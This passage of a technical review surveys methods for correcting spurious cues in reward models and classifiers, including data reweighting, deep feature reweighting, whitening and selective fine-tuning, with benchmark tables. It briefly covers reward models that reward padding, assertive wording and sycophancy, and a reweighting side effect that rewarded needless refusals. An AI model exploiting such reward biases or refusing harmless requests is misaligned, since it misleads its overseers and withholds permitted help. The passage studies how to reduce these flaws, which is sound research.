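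The method produced six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Some were familiar, such as padding and polished language, but others, including assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty, were not on Bharadwaj and colleagues' list. Assertive wording resembles the confidence that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Correcting the uncertainty bias needs care, because a reward model that learned to give a lower score for any stated error margin would penalize honest answers.

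He and colleagues then had GPT-4o add these behaviours to rejected answers, checked that the chosen answers were still better, and fine-tuned three reward models. They also fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, a control that Bharadwaj and colleagues' study lacks. Each cell gives accuracy before training, after ordinary data and after targeted data:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
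|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the improvement, so a study without this control can greatly overstate the effect of its counter-examples. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain in the first two models. The third model, the least biased at the start, gained almost nothing from the targeted data. Ordinary data also lowered accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy items in all three models, and the targeted data fully reversed this drop in only two.

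### Reweighting the data instead of rewriting it

Wang and colleagues write no new answers. They estimate how each existing training pair affects the bias, change the weight of each pair accordingly, and train the reward model again on the reweighted data. The estimate is a *susceptibility*, which measures how a benchmark loss would respond if one pair counted for more:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

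The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data well. If the copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the benchmark, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

The benchmark was RM-Bench. Besides the hard pairs, it has easy pairs, in which the right answer has the longer or more formatted style, and normal pairs, in which the styles match. A reward model that relies on style does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore chose weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the 74,508 training pairs got negative weights, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. A second version set separate targets for five subject areas, which makes fifteen in all. These are the accuracies for a reward model built on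 Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, while accuracy on normal pairs barely changed. This is consistent with the model relying less on style but judging content no better than before. The effect varied widely, with the gap vanishing for chat and staying the same for code.

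A serious side effect was that accuracy on easy pairs about harmless requests, which a model should answer, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which an answer was preferred to a short refusal and was at least twice as long. The reweighting had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently because they seemed to reward length, which removed much of the evidence against needless refusals. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on hard pairs. The fifteen-target version avoided most of the problem without this repair, but its score on RewardBench 2 fell more.

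Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, so the gains on it partly reflect optimisation for that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they consulted it when choosing their settings.

The method can target any bias that a benchmark captures, even if nobody can describe it well enough to write counter-examples. But it takes much more computation than the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who needed at most 1,000 rewritten pairs and a LoRA run for each bias. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires fully retraining the reward model. Reusing the weights for other models spreads out some of that computation. The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion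 version, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

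## Retraining only the last layer

Image classifiers often do not need the full retraining that Wang and colleagues' reweighting requires. Retraining only the last layer can be enough, because the layers below it already represent the right cue.

Kirichenko and colleagues found this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds without the 240 exceptions, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, which is worse than guessing. When they gave the same network the test birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The biased network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but it gave the background more weight than the bird when the two conflicted.

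The reverse task gave the same result. A network trained to identify the background, with the type of bird as the misleading cue, scored 36.1% in its worst group and 92.7% when the birds were removed from the images.

### Deep feature reweighting

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is Kirichenko and colleagues' method for finding better weights for the last layer. With two classes, the last layer only has to compute one score, w · φ(x) + b, and the model predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. The procedure has five steps.

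1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way. Someone who is correcting a finished model already has this network.
2. Take images that the network has not trained on and label their groups. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so the balanced subset has 532.
3. Run these images through the frozen network, save the features φ(x), and rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
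4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression. With y = +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, this means choosing w and b to minimise

   sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w · φ(x) + b))) + λ × sum of |w_j|

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

In the balanced subset, forests appear behind waterbirds as often as behind landbirds. A weight on the forest therefore doesn't help predict the label, and the last term in the formula, called an L1 penalty, pushes that weight towards zero. The gull in front of a forest from the earlier example keeps its 2 points for "waterbird" and no longer loses 3 for the background.

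The penalty matters because the ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and with only 532 images, logistic regression can easily find some that match the labels by chance. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helps for a similar reason, since each subset leaves out most of the available images. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

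The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation images, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on the full set.

Step 2 also works better with new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced subset from the original training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The network has already fitted its training examples, including the rare ones, so their features no longer look like those of new examples from the same group. A last layer retrained on those training examples learns from misleadingly easy cases.

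It is less clear whether balancing the groups requires discarding data. An alternative is to keep all the held-out images and draw from each group equally often during training. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% on CelebA this way, but *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports 87.0% with the same kind of sampling. The sampling alone therefore can't explain the poor result, and the two experiments also differed in other training settings.

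### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image tasks and two text tasks. The image tasks were Waterbirds and recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The text models were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

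The table compares DFR with Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues published together with Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. It needs group labels for all training examples, whereas DFR needs them only for the validation set.

| | Worst group: before | DFR | Group DRO | Average: before | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
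| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO on three of the four tasks and fell 3 points short on MultiNLI. It also lowered average accuracy on every task, by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

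How much that fall matters depends on where the model will be used. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training data, and in those data the background really does help. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and reported each group separately:

| Group | Before | After DFR |
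|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy rose for both rare groups and fell for both common groups, as expected of a model that relies less on the background. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 95.3%. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears on land in half the images, average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%.

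### What the frozen layers must already contain

DFR can only reweight features the network has already learned. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, too few to learn good features from scratch, so Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs. Without pretraining, the network's accuracy on its worst group was 6.9%, and DFR raised this only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

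A network can learn the core feature despite a strong spurious correlation. In one experiment, the task was to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of cases. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 0%, and DFR raised it to 80.4%. The method had trouble when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one. This happened with images that had a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the label.

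Standard ImageNet classifiers provide a more realistic test because nobody designed their biases. One such bias is that they rely more on texture than on shape. Given a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, most people answer "cat", while most of these classifiers output "elephant". *Shape bias* is the share of such pictures that a model classifies by shape.

The counter-examples for this bias were synthetic. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which an image-processing network has replaced the original textures with those of paintings, so that only the shape still indicates the label. Kirichenko and colleagues compared retraining the last layer on these images with training a whole network on them from scratch:

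| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Last layer on stylised and ordinary images | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network on stylised and ordinary images | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone produced about a fifth of the increase that full training did. The frozen layers had learned from ordinary photographs, where texture is a good guide, and they probably represent shape too poorly for any last-layer weights to compensate. On the mixture, last-layer retraining produced about 70% of the increase from full training, with almost the same accuracy. But with either method, the network trained on the mixture still relied mostly on texture.

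The effect on backgrounds was also modest. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. Their counter-examples were versions of these photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, which Xiao and colleagues had published in 2020. Before retraining on these counter-examples, the model named the class of the background instead of the object in 14.8% of test images with swapped backgrounds. Afterwards, it did so in 11.2%. The share of answers that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%.

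On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining more layers on the same small balanced set did no better than retraining only the last layer, and often did worse.

### Held-out data with the same imbalance

DFR requires group labels, which someone who doesn't yet know the spurious feature can't supply. LaBonte and colleagues therefore balanced the data only by class. Averaged over the four benchmarks, last-layer retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy with class balancing and 76% without it.

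They also split the training data at random, trained a network on one part, and retrained its last layer on the other with the classes balanced. This gave up to 17% better worst-group accuracy than training a class-balanced network on all the data, a result they called a "free lunch". Both parts had the same shortage of rare groups, so the improvement had no obvious cause.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason, starting with a hypothesis based on *neural collapse*. Late in training, a network may map all the training examples of a class to nearly the same list of features, the class average. Most of the examples in that average come from the large group, so a last layer fitted to it would share that group's bias. Examples the network has not trained on do not collapse in this way, so retraining on them might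 find a fairer boundary.

Their measurements did not support this. They measured the ratio of the variation in features within a class to the variation between class averages, which should approach zero if the features collapse. It stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and was similar on training and held-out data. The retrained layer was also still far from the boundary with the widest margin between the classes after ten times the usual number of steps, although the hypothesis assumed that retraining finds this boundary. The width of a group's margin did not predict its accuracy well.

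Hill and colleagues then varied the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the classes equal in size. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. A last layer retrained at a given balance had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that balance. On MultiNLI, perfect balance was slightly worse than partial balance.

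This explains most of the free lunch, because balancing the classes also partly balances the groups. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training portraits but 5.7% of the blond people. If blond and non-blond portraits count equally, the share of blond men rises to 2.9%. Hill and colleagues trace the rest to details of the earlier experiments. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues took the held-out images for their main comparison from the validation set, where each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the way they balanced the classes during the original training made the starting network worse, which left more room for improvement.

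When neither stage balanced the classes, retraining never improved worst-group accuracy by more than the variation between runs. Class balancing can't help on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size. There, LaBonte and colleagues' retrained model scored 64.7%, below the 69.2% of ordinary training. Hill and colleagues did find a few combinations of balancing methods in which retraining beat every fully trained network, but they can't yet explain why.

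Balancing can also mean giving the rare class a larger weight in the loss instead of discarding examples from the common one. The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too small unless the held-out examples greatly outnumber the features. For idealised data, in which each class forms a round cloud of points, and a squared-error loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

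weight = R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where R is the ratio of the class sizes, π is the share of the rare class, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature. Then R is 4 and both π and δ are 0.2, so the right weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. If δ is as large as 2π, no weight is large enough. Tests on CelebA showed the same tendency, with smaller held-out sets needing larger weights. In the Waterbirds experiment, DFR has almost four features per example, far outside the range of this formula.

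### Giving more weight to the model's mistakes

A biased model makes most of its mistakes in the rare groups, so its mistakes are a clue to which examples belong to them. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), the method of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses this clue in place of group labels. The developer trains the network on 80% of the training data and retrains the last layer on the other 20%, with a weight on each example:

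weight of example i ∝ exp(−γ p_i) / (number of examples in its class)

Here p_i is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class, and γ controls how much more weight mistakes get. For a waterbird on land with a p of 0.1 and a waterbird on water with a p of 0.9, setting γ = 4 gives weights in the ratio exp(−0.4) to exp(−3.6), or 24.5 to 1. With γ = 0, the weights are equal and the method becomes class-balanced retraining. A second term in the loss penalises the distance between the new last layer and the old one, which limits the damage to performance on the common groups.

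The four groups in Waterbirds make up 73%, 22%, 4% and 1% of the training images. At γ = 4.4, each group carried 15% to 31% of the total weight, although the method had no group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.4% on Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. These results are 1 to 3 points below DFR's.

AFR did less well on CelebA, where its accuracy in the worst group was 82.0%. The original model does badly on both blond men and blond women, and there are many more of the women, so they get most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the model's predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance the groups either. When they used the true group labels to set the weights, accuracy in the worst group rose to 86%.

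AFR also gives mislabelled examples large weights, because they look like the model's mistakes. Waterbirds is known to contain some wrong labels, and AFR works well there, so a few of them seem to do little harm. They could do more harm in a dataset with many label errors and very small groups.

Qiu and colleagues also tested both methods on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, a realistic version of the problem with hospital-specific markers. Before correction, the model's accuracy was 4.4% in its worst group and 95.3% overall. AFR raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0% but lowered overall accuracy to 70.1%, while DFR reached 59.8% in the worst group and 64.2% overall. With two possible answers, worst-group accuracy of 56–60% is only a little better than guessing. Neither corrected model seems likely to be useful in a clinic, even though the improvement in worst-group accuracy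 is the largest of any benchmark here.

LaBonte and colleagues find the informative examples another way. They compare the finished network with a copy saved early in training and fine-tune the last layer on only the held-out examples where the two disagree, which come disproportionately from the rare groups. This reached 83.9% on CelebA, 10 points more than class-balanced retraining. Only the examples where the networks disagree need labels, in some cases as few as 20.

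Both methods still use group labels to choose their settings, though AFR needs very few. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly the full improvement with five labelled images, whereas DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than no correction.

### Skin images and mixed features

Le and colleagues applied DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in the dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside the lesion, and none of the malignant cases do, so a model could learn that a patch means "benign". To create the missing fourth group, malignant cases with a patch, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing.

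| Group | Before | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, previously the worst group, rose by 21 points. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, therefore rose from 64.4% to 77.7%. Among lesions without a patch, the model now missed 14% of malignant ones instead of 36%, and classified 22% of benign ones as malignant instead of 6%.

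These figures are weak evidence that DFR removed the influence of the patch. Both malignant groups improved and both benign groups got worse, as would happen if the model had simply become more likely to predict "malignant". Such a shift is likely because malignant cases made up 12% of the training data but half of the retraining data. Before the correction, pasting a patch onto a malignant image barely changed accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. Perhaps the retrained layer distinguishes pasted patches from real ones and treats pasted ones as a sign of malignancy, much like the "looks synthetic" shortcut in generated images. Retraining on equal numbers of benign and malignant images without any patches would show how much of the change comes from balancing the classes.

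Le and colleagues found that DFR gave a weight of zero to 96% of the features in the skin model and 65% in the Waterbirds model. They mapped where in the image features responded and found some that responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, which DFR had switched off, and some that responded only to lesions, which it had kept. It had also kept features that mixed the two, including one that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

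A linear layer can't separate such a mixture because it can't change what the feature responds to. It can give the feature a smaller weight or use another feature to cancel the patch's contribution. Le and colleagues present only a few examples and say the maps may be inaccurate, so it is unclear how much these mixed features affect the model's answers. But their existence contradicts the simplest version of the argument for DFR, in which every feature is either core or spurious.

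### Whitening the features

A last layer can also favour a cue because the cue's feature has a larger scale. Suppose one feature is +5 or −5 depending on the background, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the bird. To move the score by one point, the layer needs a weight of 0.2 on the background feature or 1 on the bird feature. Training often includes an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the square of each weight. The penalty for using the bird is therefore 25 times as large (1² versus 0.2²), even if both cues predict the label equally well.

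Rescaling each feature to the same spread, as in step 3 of DFR, removes this difference but leaves another, caused by correlated features. If a hundred features all respond to the background, the layer can give each a weight of 0.01, and the total penalty is only 0.01. *Whitening* removes both differences by replacing the features with combinations that have the same spread and are uncorrelated with each other.

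Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that in whitened coordinates the ordinary L2 penalty is

penalty = τ × sum of v_j² / λ_j

where τ is the strength of the penalty, v_j is the weight on direction j and λ_j is the variance of the features in that direction. Directions in which the features vary a lot are cheap to use. Whitening the features before fitting the layer sets every λ_j to 1 and removes the preference.

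With class-balanced training and no group labels, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over features rescaled one at a time. It also helped on CelebA, but on MultiNLI the difference was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed for the correct answer. The method relies on the spurious cue accounting for much of the variation in the features, which may not be true of a new bias.

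Adding whitening to DFR or AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The version of Waterbirds used had only 13 validation images in the smallest group, so DFR had at most 52 images to fit the layer on, and whitening might have helped less with more data. But whitening takes little computation, and the most it lowered worst-group accuracy in these tests was 0.8 points, with a method other than DFR or AFR on MultiNLI.

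### Language models

The text results above come from BERT and, in one of Holstege and colleagues' checks, DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind. Both were classifiers, with a last layer that chooses between two or three labels. A model that writes text uses its output layer for every word, so changing that layer's weights to correct one bias would affect all its answers. Equal groups would also be hard to define when every token in the vocabulary is a label.

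Research on spurious correlations in larger language models has mostly used methods other than last-layer retraining. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters to make a prediction in two steps, each designed to avoid the bias. With only 100 training examples, these models did better than conventionally fine-tuned models and some larger models on tests of causal and logical reasoning, including on questions unlike those in training.

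*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. The spurious cue agreed with the target in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best on every task.

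Reward models look like a better fit for last-layer retraining, because their last layer usually produces a single score, r = w · φ. The standard loss for a pair of answers then becomes

loss = −log σ(w · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))

which is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. To correct a length bias in the manner of DFR, a developer would collect equal numbers of pairs in which people preferred the longer and the shorter answer, freeze the language model and fit w again. None of the experiments above tried this, and it could work only if the frozen features separate length from quality better than Le and colleagues' skin model separated patches from lesions.

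## Choosing which other layers or parameters to retrain

When the frozen layers represent the right cue poorly, or the model is a chat model, the developer has to train weights in layers before the last one. Training all of these weights on a small set of counter-examples risks damaging unrelated abilities, so there are several methods for choosing which ones to train.

### Matching the layers to the change in the data

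Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested which part of an image classifier to train when the data change. They trained each network on a large dataset and then fine-tuned it on a small sample from a changed version of that dataset. In each run they trained one block of layers and froze the rest. (A ResNet-50 has four blocks and a final layer.) The table compares the best single block with training everything:

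| What changed | Dataset | Before | All layers | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Subtypes within each class | Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Subtypes within each class | Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Labels swapped | CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
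| Link between background and label | Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Link between gender and label | CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The starting figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are too low to be averages over balanced groups, so they are probably worst-group accuracies.

A two-layer network shows why the position of the retrained layer matters. Its output is v · φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last layer and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a camera fault multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A. Changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes the fault exactly. Changing only the last layer may not, because the frozen first layer can lose information about the altered inputs. If instead every label changes sign, reversing the sign of v fixes the problem. But if v stays frozen and all its weights are positive, no change to the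 first layer can fix it, because the output can never be negative.

Lee and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the weights of one block at a time. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%. Training all layers gave 87.8%, and training only the last layer gave 33.7%.

Bias from a misleading background can be corrected by retraining the top layers of the network, because the birds and forests look the same in the balanced data as in the biased data and only their relation to the label differs. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings with DFR.

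Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested a rule, Auto-RGN, that needs only one run. For every *tensor* (one weight matrix or one list of constants), it computes

relative gradient norm = size of the gradient / size of the weights

and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. Each tensor's learning rate is the ordinary rate multiplied by its result, so tensors with relatively large gradients change most. Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it only tied. For a spurious correlation, then, trying the blocks one by one is still worth the extra runs.

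### AIM-Fair's selection with synthetic faces

Balanced synthetic images differ from the biased real ones in both balance and appearance, so training on them can make the network better on generated images but worse on real ones. In *AIM-Fair*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to train only the parameters that respond to the difference in balance but not to the one in appearance.

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to detect smiles from 20,000 real CelebA portraits in which smiling correlated strongly with gender. It performed worst on smiling men. The correction has five steps.

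1. GPT-4 writes varied descriptions of portraits, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns them into faces for every group.
2. The developer assembles three datasets: the real, biased portraits (R), synthetic portraits with the same bias (S₁) and balanced synthetic portraits (S₂).
3. A script computes the average gradient g of the loss on each dataset, without updating the network, and takes two differences for every parameter:

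   Δ₁ = |g(R) − g(S₁)| and Δ₂ = |g(S₁) − g(S₂)|

4. The script ranks the parameters twice, from the smallest Δ₁ upwards and from the largest Δ₂ downwards, and keeps those in the top k of both lists.
5. The developer trains only these parameters on the balanced synthetic portraits.

R and S₁ have the same bias but different kinds of image, so Δ₁ measures the response to synthetic images. S₁ and S₂ contain the same kind of image but differ in bias, so Δ₂ measures the response to the bias. Here is the selection for five invented parameters with k = 3:

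| Parameter | g(R) | g(S₁) | g(S₂) | Δ₁ (rank) | Δ₂ (rank) | Train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 (4) | 0.02 (4) | No |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.02 (2) | 0.50 (1) | Yes |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.05 (3) | 0.30 (3) | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.50 (5) | 0.40 (2) | No |
| E | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 (1) | 0.01 (5) | No |

D responds strongly to the bias, but it stays frozen because it responds even more strongly to synthetic images. With k = 4, A would also qualify, although it has almost nothing to do with the bias.

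The real selection is much less strict than this example. Zhao and colleagues select whole tensors, of which a ResNet-18 has 62, and got their best results with k = 55. Each list therefore excludes only seven tensors, so the method trains between 48 and 55 of the 62, which is practically full fine-tuning with a few tensors frozen.

To measure fairness they use *equalised odds*, which requires a classifier to have the same error rates for men and women. Among smiling people, one can subtract the accuracy for one gender from the accuracy for the other, and likewise among people who aren't smiling. Zhao and colleagues define their measure as the average of the two differences, but their ResNet-18 figures match the larger one. The table calls it the gap, and zero is ideal:

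| What was trained on synthetic faces | Accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 89.2% | 71.5% | 23.8 |
| Everything | 88.8% | 82.7% | 6.8 |
| One block (best choice) | 90.0% | 80.6% | 12.5 |
| Everything except one block (best choice) | 89.1% | 83.5% | 7.0 |
| A random selection (best of four sizes) | 89.3% | 82.2% | 9.1 |
| AIM-Fair's selection | 89.0% | 84.2% | 6.1 |

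Training only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% and a gap of 17.5 points, so most of the improvement came from training the deeper layers on balanced faces. The selection rule improved worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points over full fine-tuning, but by only 0.7 points over the simpler method of freezing one well-chosen block.

The selection rule helped more when age was the misleading cue. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 87.9%, whereas AIM-Fair's selection kept it at 90.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8%. Its gap was slightly larger than that of full fine-tuning, at 5.4 against 4.4. Last-layer training also did fairly well, with 90.1% accuracy, 85.2% worst-group accuracy and a gap of 8.6. On UTKFace, where the network had to recognise gender and the misleading cue was ethnicity, AIM-Fair's selection had 0.4 points higher accuracy than full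 fine-tuning, 1.3 points higher worst-group accuracy and a gap 0.6 points smaller.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with LoRA only on a small vision transformer, an image model built like a language model. For smiling and gender, LoRA reached 90.8% accuracy overall and 86.2% in the worst group, while their method reached 90.9% and 87.8%. Full fine-tuning did worse than both, at 89.4% and 84.0%. LoRA had a slightly smaller gap (3.1 against 3.3), here calculated as the average of the two differences. LoRA is therefore a strong alternative, and it requires neither a biased synthetic dataset nor a ranking.

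The selection also depends on how closely the synthetic bias matches the real one. The figures above come from a biased synthetic set with a ratio of 1:9, like the real data. With ratios of 2:8, 3:7 and 4:6, the gaps were 7.3, 7.7 and 8.8, all worse than with full fine-tuning. A developer without group labels has to estimate the ratio, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using the network's errors on its training data as a guide.

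AIM-Fair gains little when the bias is small. For a network that recognised gender, with age as the cue, it raised accuracy in the worst group only from 93.5% to 93.9% and lowered overall accuracy from 97.2% to 96.0%.

### Why the final layer was the wrong place for synthetic faces

In a preliminary experiment, Zhao and colleagues froze one part of the network at a time and trained the rest on synthetic faces. Freezing only the final layer raised worst-group accuracy and narrowed the gap, but lowered overall accuracy somewhat. Freezing only the second block kept accuracy high but left the network less fair. Freezing only the first block kept the gap small and improved both overall and worst-group accuracy.

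These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the last layer was the best place to correct a misleading cue. The difference probably comes from the data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on balanced real photographs, so the frozen layers produced the same kind of features in training as in testing. A last layer fitted to synthetic faces learns from features that the frozen layers may not produce for real faces, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain its weak results.

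They also report that most of the selected tensors were in early layers. This is weak evidence about where the bias is. At least 48 of the 62 tensors were selected, so the selection can't have been sharply concentrated anywhere. Freezing the whole first block also did no obvious harm.

### Soft masks and penalties on change

AIM-Fair either trains a tensor or freezes it. SWiFT, a method that Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, developed for medical images, gives each weight a *soft mask* between 0 and 1 instead and multiplies its gradient by that number:

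mask = tanh(importance for bias / importance for prediction)

SWiFT measures a weight's importance for bias by the squared gradient of a fairness measure, and its importance for prediction by the squared gradient of the ordinary loss. It rescales both within each layer. A weight with importance 0.8 for bias and 0.2 for prediction gets a mask of almost 1, so it changes freely. If the two values are swapped, the mask is 0.24 and the weight changes about a quarter as much. After training the lower layers this way, SWiFT sets the last-layer weights with the highest masks to zero and trains that layer.

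Yan and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 that distinguished melanoma from other skin lesions and did so differently for light and dark skin. They used about 3,600 real images with equal numbers of each skin tone, and a tenth of the original number of training epochs. These are the results on Fitzpatrick-17k, a dataset from a different source. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and the last column is the violation of equalised odds:

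| Training | AUC | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.586 | 0.159 |
| Last layer only | 0.571 | 0.113 |
| All weights, with a fairness term in the loss | 0.587 | 0.123 |
| Hard mask (earlier version of the method) | 0.651 | 0.114 |
| Soft mask (SWiFT) | 0.668 | 0.096 |

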